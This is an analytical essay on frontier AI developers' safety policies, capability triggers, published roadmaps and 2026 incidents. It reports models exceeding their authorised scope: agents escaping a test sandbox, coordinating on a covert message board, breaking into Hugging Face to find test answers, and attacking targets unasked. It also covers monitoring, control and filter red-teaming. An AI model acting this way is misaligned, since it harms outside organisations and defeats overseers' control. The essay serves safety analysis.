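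The thresholds are also harder to measure than a water level. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a model that could replace one of a few hundred leading specialists for a well-funded team. To tell whether a model has reached it, evaluators would have to judge how much such a specialist contributes and how much of that the model can supply. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in great detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. That lets a company use better tests as researchers invent them, but two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the argument is strong enough.

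The threshold for automated research is more exact. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The company would also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubled in speed, with two years' progress in one, probably because AI was doing the research. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is a factor of 9, and a year at double speed brings a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

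Frontier safety policies also offer fewer routes than a pathways map. When the Thames Barrier nears its limit, the agency can improve it, replace it or store floodwater elsewhere. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer must usually add the required safeguards or hold the model back. If the safeguards aren't ready, it must either hold the model back, which is the option a company under competitive pressure least wants, or change the policy. A plan with more routes might prepare the developer to release a weaker version of the model, release the model only to a few vetted customers, or agree with rivals to wait.

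### How early should the trigger be?

A developer can find the latest safe trigger by counting back from the danger, as Ramsbottom and Reeder did. Suppose a company needs nine months to build the safeguards for a dangerous capability, and two months to test a model and agree on what the results mean. It needs 11 months' warning. If the capability doubles every four months, 11 months contain 11/4 = 2.75 doublings, and the capability grows by a factor of 2^2.75, or about 6.7. The trigger must therefore sit at 1/6.7, or about 15%, of the dangerous level. In general,

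trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time/doubling time)

With a doubling time of seven months, the capability grows only about threefold in 11 months, and the trigger can wait until about 34%. Estimates of the doubling time vary at least that much. They come mainly from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this "time horizon" had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019 to 2025. A correction in March, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, so 89 days is probably a little too short. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability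 advancing?* (May 2026), for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about four months.

| Doubling time | Trigger with 11 months' lead time | Trigger with 14 months' lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 7% | 4% |
| 4 months | 15% | 9% |
| 7 months | 34% | 25% |

The last column shows what happens if the safeguards take a year instead of nine months. A three-month delay, which is common in engineering projects, lowers the four-month trigger from 15% to 9% of the dangerous level.

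Overestimating the doubling time is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the company sets the trigger at 15% and the doubling time turns out to be seven months, it has about 19 months before the dangerous model arrives and finishes its safeguards eight months early. If it sets the trigger at 34% and the doubling time turns out to be four months, it has only about six months, and the model arrives nearly five months before the safeguards are ready. Mengesha points out that false alarms also do damage, because they erode the credibility of the warnings and create pressure to relax the standard. An early trigger is easier to defend if it first sets off work that takes few resources, such as designing the safeguards, and leaves the more demanding steps until later.

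The formula also assumes that capability rises continuously, but it rises in steps, with each new model. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and each is twice as capable as the last. A model at 14% of the dangerous level doesn't set off a trigger at 15%. The next model, at 28%, does, but only eight months later the company finishes one at 112%. The company would need a trigger at 12.5% to be sure of having 11 months before a model reaches the dangerous level. Google DeepMind's framework addresses this problem with alert thresholds, which should warn the company if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

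The most serious difficulty arises if AI speeds up its own development. Halving the doubling time squares the fraction at which a trigger should be set, so a trigger set at 15% would need to move to about 2%. Reaching Anthropic's threshold for automated research is partly a sign that AI has already sped up its own development. Once progress has doubled in speed, any trigger the company set for the old speed, including those for weapons, comes too late. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem, since it says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research may be sensible.

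A time horizon is also an imperfect signpost. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so a longer horizon doesn't show how much a model could help someone make a weapon. A 50% success rate is too high a threshold for some dangers, because an attacker who can try a hundred times may need to succeed only once. A time horizon, like any capability score, gives no evidence about a model's aims.

No one has established which time horizon would be dangerous either, and the range METR can measure may be too short. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the trigger is set at 15% of the dangerous horizon, these measurements can give timely warning only of dangers that begin below about 108 hours, less than three working weeks. If a model became dangerous when it could do two months' work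 unaided, the trigger would be above the range METR can measure reliably.

### Did the triggers hold?

Anthropic and OpenAI both faced decisions in 2026 that tested their rules. Anthropic changed its rule before having to apply it, while OpenAI judged that one of its models had reached the company's highest threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had promised from the start to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions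 to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic won't commit to following the recommendations on its own, though it has made some commitments that apply when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Mengesha wrote that frontier safety policies contain firm commitments to halt, but Anthropic's no longer does.

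Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish a correction, which adjusts a plan, from a reassessment, which reopens a plan because its main assumptions clearly no longer hold. Anthropic's change was a reassessment, but it rested on a forecast. The company feared that a careful developer might pause while careless ones went ahead, a situation it said had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. No signpost in the old policy had reached a value that called for dropping the pledge.

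GPT-6 Astra tested OpenAI's April 2025 framework. The framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It calls for a halt to further development of such a model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*.

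OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes what followed. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts) for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

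The trigger had some effect. OpenAI restricted its work when it couldn't rule out the danger, as a cautious adaptive plan should, and it limited what it released. But the restrictions lasted only weeks, and OpenAI itself decided that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents also prompted some of the pauses, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold alone would have led the company to do. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters said that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

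OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity at launch on 5 February 2026, and its models reached Critical about seven months later. A company that needed 11 months to prepare for Critical, and started when its models reached High, would have been about four months late.

### Dangers that fall between the triggers

Mengesha criticises current triggers as "internally focused and siloed by hazard category". These triggers depend on what a company measures in its own models, and each danger has its own threshold. A model could stay just below the thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons without triggering either, though a criminal might combine the two abilities to do something that would be impossible with only one.

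Astra illustrates the problem. The UK AI Security Institute tested a version before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task by tampering with software they relied on, though nobody had asked it to. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. A developer that classed this as a cyber danger would probably respond with limits on what users may request. But those limits address people who ask for attacks, and here the model attacked unasked, which is a question of its aims. Each team could regard the finding as mainly the other's business. (With the filters on, the model might have done so less often.)

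Signposts inside a company can also miss harm that shows up outside it. Mengesha's examples include severe psychological harm to vulnerable users and AI agents that help commit crimes on a large scale. He proposes that developers add outside measures of a model's effects on society. The Thames plan's ten indicators similarly include public attitudes to flood risk and the number of people on the floodplain, as well as sea level. For a developer, outside signposts might include successful attacks reported by hospitals and banks, or a rival's release of a model without comparable safeguards. However, harm to society is a late signal, so it suits dangers that build up gradually and is of little use for a sudden catastrophe.

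Companies have reasons to avoid such arrangements. According to Mengesha, written triggers expose the trade-offs a company is making and limit its managers' discretion, while vagueness helps it bargain with regulators and competitors. Signposts also take money and staff to maintain, and without these resources they become periodic check-ins that give no early warning.

### Should a commitment be open to revision?

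A developer that learns something important should be able to change its policy. A rule written in 2023 could require useless tests of a 2026 model and fail to cover its real dangers. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026, which shows how quickly policies can go out of date. Anthropic also makes a serious argument that if one company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped may lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

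The objection is that a company most wants to revise a commitment when keeping it becomes expensive, which is when others are relying on it. A small example with invented numbers shows how much weight each argument deserves. Two developers each decide whether to hold back a dangerous model. The table gives the value of each outcome to one developer, counting its profits and its share of the public's safety.

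| | The other holds back | The other goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 8 | 2 |
| Go ahead | 10 | 4 |

Suppose two developers each choose whether to go ahead with a dangerous model or hold back. Each gets 2 more by going ahead, whatever the other does, so both go ahead and get 4, although each would get 8 if both held back. Critics argue that pledges either developer can revise at will don't help, because each expects the other to revise. Anthropic argues against being bound alone, because the bound developer would get 2 while its rival got 10, and the public would still face a dangerous model. Both arguments are correct, but they concern different situations.

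If each developer pledged to hold back as long as the other does, both could get a payoff of 8. The pledge works only if each can check what the other is doing, which is difficult while a model is still inside a company. Mengesha suggests financial bonds that a company would lose if it failed to act when it reached its own declared trigger. With a bond of 3, going ahead would be worth 7 if the other developer holds back and 1 if it doesn't, and holding back would be better in both cases. The bond has to exceed the gain from going ahead, which could be enormous for a leading model, and someone other than the company has to decide whether the trigger was reached. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

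The kind of evidence that prompts a revision also matters. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after experiments showed that the work was safer than people had feared. The Environment Agency moved its deadlines after it got better estimates of how often it would have to close the barrier. Anthropic loosened its pledge because of what its rivals might do, which may be a good reason to change strategy but doesn't make any model less dangerous. A policy could treat the two kinds of evidence differently. The company could tighten its safeguards at once on its own authority, but loosen them only after publishing its reasons and getting an outside body to agree. This rule would slow some justified changes, and the company could still repeal it unless a law or contract prevented that.

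## What kind of plans have frontier developers published?

Frontier safety policies set out what a company will do when a model reaches a threshold, but they give much less information about how the company expects to make a far more capable model safe. Developers discuss that in other documents, which differ in how much analysis they contain, how closely they link different kinds of safety work, and how far ahead they commit the company.

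### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety contains the most analysis. Shah and colleagues plan for an AI system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030. They distinguish four sources of severe harm. In misuse, a person uses a model to cause harm. In misalignment, the model knowingly does something harmful that its developer didn't intend. In a mistake, the model causes unintended harm without knowing it. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault.

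The paper deals only with misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes, because Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most of the severe ones, and structural risks, which they think often call for new norms or institutions that a developer can't easily supply.

They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that has no harmful aims. Developers would get better at judging a model's work, partly by using other AI systems as assistants, and would then train the model on those judgements. They would also have to find out which situations need judging for the model to behave well in new ones. The second is for a model that is misaligned despite this training. The company would treat it as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

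Suppose that training has an 80% chance of producing a well-aligned model, and that monitoring would stop 70% of badly aligned ones. If the two lines fail independently, the chance of harm is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. But both depend on someone recognising bad behaviour, and a model that fooled its trainers may be good at fooling its monitors too. If monitoring stops only 30% of the models that get past training, the chance of harm is 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. (These numbers are invented.)

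Shah and colleagues do link the two lines at one important point. They say that monitoring a model during training is useful, but that if the developer also rewards the model for satisfying the monitor, the model may learn to hide its bad behaviour. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI similarly urges caution about training a model not to express undesired reasoning, because that could encourage deception.

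The paper commits Google DeepMind to fairly little in advance. Shah and colleagues want an "anytime" approach that the company could put into practice quickly if powerful AI came sooner than expected. They therefore mostly favour measures that fit current training methods over ones with stronger theoretical guarantees that might not be ready. They leave to future work the new risks of superintelligence and the possibility that a system's goals drift over time.

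The paper also describes unsolved problems within its scope. Researchers have not found a reliable way to remove a dangerous ability from a model, and doing so might also damage useful abilities. Red-teaming, in which people attack a company's safeguards to find weaknesses, can measure how hard it is to get at a dangerous ability, but researchers can't yet turn that into an estimate of the overall risk. Like the Dutch Delta Programme, the paper combines comprehensive analysis with incremental commitments, but the Dutch planners also decide what to build first and when.

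### OpenAI's principles and Anthropic's three scenarios

OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment" (2025) is much shorter. It lists five principles: embracing uncertainty, defence in depth, methods that scale, human control and community effort. Embracing uncertainty means learning about safety from using real systems as well as from theory. Defence in depth means stacking safeguards so that a single failure isn't enough to cause a disaster. Methods that scale work better as models become more capable. OpenAI relates each principle to things it already does.

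Principles like these are common rules in Thompson's sense, but they help less when two of them conflict, and OpenAI's staff have to settle such conflicts some other way. For example, if people read every transcript of a model's work, they keep a good deal of control, but they can't read millions of transcripts a day. Another AI could read that many, but the team would give up some control.

Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) starts from three possible futures. In the optimistic one, existing safety techniques are nearly sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a great deal of research could prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job would be to collect evidence of this and warn the world. The company chose a portfolio of research to cover these futures. The Future of Life Institute counts six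 research areas in this portfolio, from tools for examining how a model works internally to studies of how AI affects society.

Of the three documents, this is the closest to a robust strategy. Better tests of whether a model is safe would be useful in all three futures, because they could reassure people in the optimistic one and alarm them in the pessimistic one. An adaptive plan would also need a signpost to show which future has arrived, which is harder to provide. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. By then the company would have many customers and investors who wanted it to continue.

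Later writing by people at Anthropic puts more weight on detecting problems. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he wanted tools that could reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. In "Putting up Bumpers", published that year, Sam Bowman, a researcher there, proposed testing models continually with overlapping methods, so that one method could catch what another missed. This approach is still trial and error, though with many more chances to notice an error, and it depends on at least one test working on a model that is trying to pass them all.

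### Anthropic's dated goals

Unlike these documents, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap has a schedule. The company introduced it in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI describes it as a detailed list of non-binding goals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, guessed that Anthropic keeps the goals outside the policy because it updates them often.

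Anthropic (2026) publishes its goals because many of them require people in different departments to work together, and it hopes that a public promise will act as a "forcing function". It uses the roadmap to link decisions that its teams might otherwise make separately. The table combines the current roadmap with the archive in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Area | Target | Status on 19 October 2026 |
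|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | Safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Begin ambitious "moonshot" security projects | Security | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Roadmap for policymakers | Policy | 1 July 2026 | Met by 8 July, in Anthropic's view |
| First phase of a highly isolated research environment | Security | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
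| Prototype for checking which weights produced an output | Security | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Training and tests in line with Claude's constitution | Alignment | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Internal red-teaming that outdoes outside volunteers | Safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 |
| Policy proposal on outside evaluators working inside companies | Policy | 15 December 2026 | Open |
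| Automated investigation of attacks | Safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of all critical AI development work | Several | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Policy proposal on the pace of AI development | Policy | 15 January 2027 | Open |
| Wide-ranging improvements to security | Security | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Anthropic assesses its own progress and counts most of the closed goals as met, though some of the early ones only required it to write a report or choose a project. The red-teaming goal was more demanding. Anthropic had been paying outsiders who found ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It built an automated system to do the same and compared the two on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied it in the other. It took one or two days, compared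 with weeks or months for the outsiders.

That is a clear result on a test the company had set itself eight months earlier. It is narrow, because the reported comparison left out chemical weapons, which the original goal included. It is also a little worrying, because a well-funded attacker could presumably build a similar system.

Anthropic's project on isolated networks shows how much a detailed plan can change within a few months. In February, Anthropic suggested building a small imitation of a research environment under extreme security. In May, it postponed the first phase by four and a half months, partly to move people to more urgent security work, and said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible in the next year or two. By October, it had built prototypes, measured how much they slowed its work, and was planning to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.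 It had put little effort into physical security, which was also part of the goal. Anthropic would probably have done worse if it had fixed the whole programme in February or cancelled it in May.

Anthropic did less well on its alignment goal, which concerned Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. It had promised thorough attempts to find flaws in its own arguments that its models were aligned, but reports that these were less extensive than intended. It also checked a sample of its training data and rewards for conflicts with the constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. That is reasonable if the existing reviews are good, but the goal was to look for conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so finding nothing new is weak evidence about conflicts that Claude would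 miss.

Anthropic had stated its confidence in each goal beforehand, so readers can check its judgement. It was highly confident about the parts of its alignment tests that didn't depend on examining a model's internal workings, and only moderately confident about the parts that did. All its recent system cards (the reports that accompany new models) include evidence from the models' internal workings, and the shortfall was in the part it had been more confident about.

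Since retiring this goal, Anthropic has had no dated goal for alignment, apart from a standing promise to publish changes to the constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on them. It says it is considering which alignment goals would be most effective. Setting no target may be more honest than inventing one, given how little anyone knows about measuring a model's aims, but it leaves the roadmap with the least detail on alignment, where failure could be worst.

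The dates don't fit together perfectly either. Anthropic thinks its AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. But its target for its broadest security improvements is July 2027. If the early date proves right, AI systems could be doing most of the company's research some months before it finishes protecting them. The published roadmap groups its goals by area, such as security and policy, but doesn't name anyone responsible for them, so outsiders can't tell who is supposed to deal with the gap.

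### How outside reviewers grade the plans

Meta and xAI have published less about their long-term plans. Meta has a Frontier AI Framework with capability thresholds. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that open-source models are safer than closed ones because more people can examine them, but in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 contains numerical thresholds for a few critical risks. The Future of Life Institute found no strategy for existential safety at either company in 2025, though it thought both had begun to engage with the subject.

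Its latest assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July and graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. One of its six domains is existential safety, meaning how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers considered four things:

- the company's strategy for preventing catastrophe, including alignment, control, governance and planning;
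- the technical measures it uses to detect and restrain misaligned models inside the company;
- its published research on extreme risks;
- its help for outside safety researchers, such as funding or access to models.

Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. (The index's summary lists the highest grade as C−, but no company in its results table received more than a D+.) Existential safety was the weakest domain across the industry. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the three leaders each received a D and the other companies an F.

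The reviewers gave some credit to Anthropic's misuse filters, OpenAI's call for global institutions that could slow development, Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring, and Meta's rules on loss of control, but judged such efforts "entirely inadequate". They objected that developers rely on examining models' internal workings and reading their written reasoning, when "detection is not prevention". That is true of a tool that only produces a report, but a monitor that can block an action before the model completes it does prevent harm.

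The reviewers also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety group, and that it assess the risks of using a model internally before doing so widely. It remained unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. xAI had exact numerical thresholds but no procedure connecting a breach of them to a decision about release.

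Reviewers chose their own weights for the four criteria, so a company's grade for existential safety is not a grade for its strategy alone. A small drop in score, from 2.31 to 2.28, also lowered OpenAI's overall grade from C+ to C between the two editions, because it crossed a grade boundary. In its evidence for the 2025 edition, the institute listed Google DeepMind's paper as a detailed research agenda but recorded "no explicit strategy" for ensuring control or alignment. Someone who thinks a research agenda is all that anyone could honestly offer at this stage would have graded the company more generously.

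Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute isn't neutral. It has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that businesses using its models can add whatever safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on the few companies that decide in private what is safe for everyone.

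Mistral has a point about concentrated power, and a business that wants to make a model safer may well be able to do so. But a criminal can download the same model and remove its controls, and Mistral cannot recall it. The reply also does not address the reviewers' main criticism, that Mistral's leaders play down extreme risks and have described no strategy for alignment or control.

### Clymer's playbook

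Some researchers have tried to write the kind of plan that they think developers lack. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer drew up a playbook for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma. He began with the outcomes that Magma could reasonably aim for:

1. Magma builds AI systems trustworthy enough to take over both AI development and safety research from its human staff.
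2. Magma joins other developers in a long, coordinated pause, and uses the time for safety research.
3. Magma gives up its place at the frontier and lets others overtake it.

Clymer then suggested priorities for the period before AI greatly speeds up AI research. Magma should improve its models' capabilities aggressively. It should spend most of its safety resources on preparing for later, more dangerous systems, and relatively little on the risks of present ones. Most of that effort should go into raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to have AI systems do safety research, and preparing for extreme security.

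The playbook links decisions more tightly than the developers' own statements do, because Clymer chose the priorities with the outcomes in mind. Extreme security, for instance, helps achieve the first two outcomes. A thief who stole the weights could misuse the AI researchers Magma depended on, or keep developing the model while everyone else paused. Clymer also gives few dates, so the plan won't become outdated just because AI progresses faster or slower than he expected.

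The advice to advance capabilities aggressively is the easiest part of the playbook to dispute. If three careful companies all follow it, each makes the others hurry, and they reach the dangerous period sooner and less prepared. The advice also suits a company's commercial interests so well that its leaders might follow it and neglect the rest of the playbook. In its favor, a company at the frontier has more influence over its rivals and better models to study, and present models are less dangerous than later ones will be.

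### Plans with more branches

Others propose "breadth-first" plans. They argue that most safety plans are depth-first, meaning that they describe one path in detail and depend on every step succeeding. They identify at least eight conditions that must hold for Google DeepMind's approach to work. If eight conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

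A breadth-first planner would first list a few very different measures and the main assumption behind each, looking for measures that would still work if the assumptions behind the others failed. The planner would add detail later. If three independent measures each had a 50% chance of preventing catastrophe, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%.

That calculation assumes the developer has the resources to do all three properly. If it splits one budget three ways and each measure's chance of success falls from 50% to 20%, the combined chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, slightly worse than the 50% from spending everything on one measure. Pursuing several options is therefore most useful in choosing and planning, where adding another takes a page of writing. It is harder to justify for work that needs a minimum level of resources, such as protecting weights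 from a foreign intelligence service.

Advocates of breadth-first plans accept that Google DeepMind's two lines of defence already provide some breadth. Shah and colleagues deliberately left out some parts of the problem. They describe technical work as only half of the picture and expect governance to provide the rest, particularly common standards that would keep competition from eroding safety. A broader plan would include what the company should do if governments don't set those standards.

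*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes closer to this model. It compares four courses the world could take: an internationally enforced halt, an American national project, light regulation of private companies, and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's dangerous projects. Barnett and Scher favour building the means to enforce a halt. The comparison is mainly useful to governments, since no single developer could bring about most of these courses, but a developer could still use it to check which of its own plans would work in each case.

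### Would a detailed plan be obsolete before use?

Developers have given reasons for not writing fuller plans. In "Planning for AGI and beyond" (2023), OpenAI argued for iterative deployment partly because what seems right in theory often plays out more strangely in practice. Shah and colleagues ask readers to treat their approach as exploratory because safety research is advancing quickly. Anthropic warns that its roadmap may change as it learns how best to reduce the main risks.

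On this view, a developer that today wrote out its safety measures for a 2028 model would be describing a system nobody has seen, and staff might follow the plan after its assumptions had failed. Anthropic's experience with isolated networks supports the argument, since the company changed its view of them twice in eight months. It also gave up on setting a further public goal for data retention, because other internal processes were already advancing that work and it thought another deadline wouldn't help.

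The argument applies most strongly to detailed instructions for systems far in the future. It applies less to a list of outcomes and assumptions, like Clymer's or a breadth-first plan, because outcomes and assumptions change less often than technical methods. Some work also takes so long that a developer has to begin before it knows the details. Anthropic's prototypes helped it learn which systems would take longest to change, knowledge that will stay useful even if it later chooses a different design.

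Rapid progress makes plans go out of date sooner, but it also leaves less time to make them. If AI had sped up its own development, a company's executives might have only days to decide how to respond to a worrying test result, and even an outdated list of options could be better than having none.

### What is published and what is practised

A company may plan more carefully than its public documents suggest. Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers. All its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can read the complete version. That version may therefore cover some of what the public one leaves open, including who is responsible for each goal.

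The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a poor strategy from poor disclosure. For example, it has too little evidence to judge how much companies invest in protecting their models' weights, so a company with excellent security might get little credit for it. An F for existential safety is good evidence that a company has published very little, but weaker evidence that it has no plan. In the institute's 2025 survey, the Chinese developer Z.ai said it had no explicit strategy yet but was working on one.

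Public documents can also make a company look better prepared than it is. The Future of Life Institute assumes that official accounts are truthful because it can't verify them. It found that reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and reviewer for the institute, accused companies of planning to release systems even when it is demonstrably unsafe, though the published grades don't establish this for any particular release.

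Anthropic's log of changes gives outsiders a little evidence of what the company does in practice. It shows that Anthropic stopped routinely checking its training data, postponed a security project, and now digitally signs all its internal model output, which has already exposed one harmless fault. But the log contains only what Anthropic chooses to record. The company has promised to let independent evaluators work inside it with deeper access to its models and internal information. It plans to propose by December how governments could support such access, including who would pay the evaluators and how they would stay independent. These evaluators could compare the complete roadmap with what the teams are doing, which no one outside the company can do now.

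## Which safety decisions need a joint plan, and which can be left to one team?

Outsiders can learn little from published plans about how a developer's teams work together day to day. They can learn more from the incidents of 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had to explain how models being tested had broken into other organisations' computers.

### Three warnings before the attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. Its evaluators had switched off the filters that normally block such work to see the models' full ability. They relied on an isolated test environment to keep the AI agents off the internet, but the agents could still use a shared service that supplied them with software. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out through that service. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems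 while looking for answers to the test.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times before then:

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the message board in June |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious activity to a cyber test whose agents were communicating through the shared service | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
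| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service | They took it offline and repaired it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |

The people who responded on 27 June knew about the message board, but in early July the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents either didn't know about it or didn't see why it mattered.

This probably affected the repair. The fixes OpenAI lists for 5 and 6 July all changed the service or how agents could use it. But some of the agents came from a model that had been in training while earlier agents were using the message board. On 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, they set up a new board in a different way. Someone who understood both the service and the model's training might have expected this.

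Several functions had relied on one another without checking:

- The evaluators could safely switch off the filters only if the isolation held.
- The isolation held only if the shared service was secure. Staff had set up the environment to balance security against researchers' needs, based on what they then knew about the threat.
- The people who trained the models expected the agents to solve tasks in the intended way. Some tasks were impossible, and training sometimes rewarded agents that found forbidden ways around an obstacle.
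- The staff who monitored models' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work, which left research and tests more dependent on the other safeguards.
- The on-call staff seem to have treated strange behaviour inside a cyber test as part of the test.

These assumptions are reconstructed from OpenAI's account of what each safeguard was for and how staff responded. OpenAI doesn't set them out team by team.

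Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI said only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. METR and Redwood Research examined the incident independently. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review can't establish why the warnings of May and June had so little effect.

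### A test environment that someone else ran

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own test records, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission. The tests ran in an outside organisation's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. The models had been told they had no internet access. The earliest incident dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar.

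Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its automated reviews generally covered only a sample of test records, after the tests had finished. The instructions to the model and the light monitoring therefore both depended on an outside partner getting one setting right. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that setting before every evaluation, which suggests that nobody reliably did so before.

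In early April, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers into safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort began more than three months before the July disclosures, so it was not a response to them.

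It also missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, as Anthropic acknowledges. Hundreds of people worked towards one goal for months and still left out an important part of the problem, so a joint plan may not cover everything.

### Where organisation is a poor explanation

Another company had written the software for OpenAI's shared service, and nobody knew about its flaws before the agents found them. Better communication would therefore not have revealed the flaws. When OpenAI repaired one, agents found another within days.

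Poor links between teams also don't explain why the models tried to get out. OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A single team could have found many of the unsolved tasks by checking its own test more carefully.

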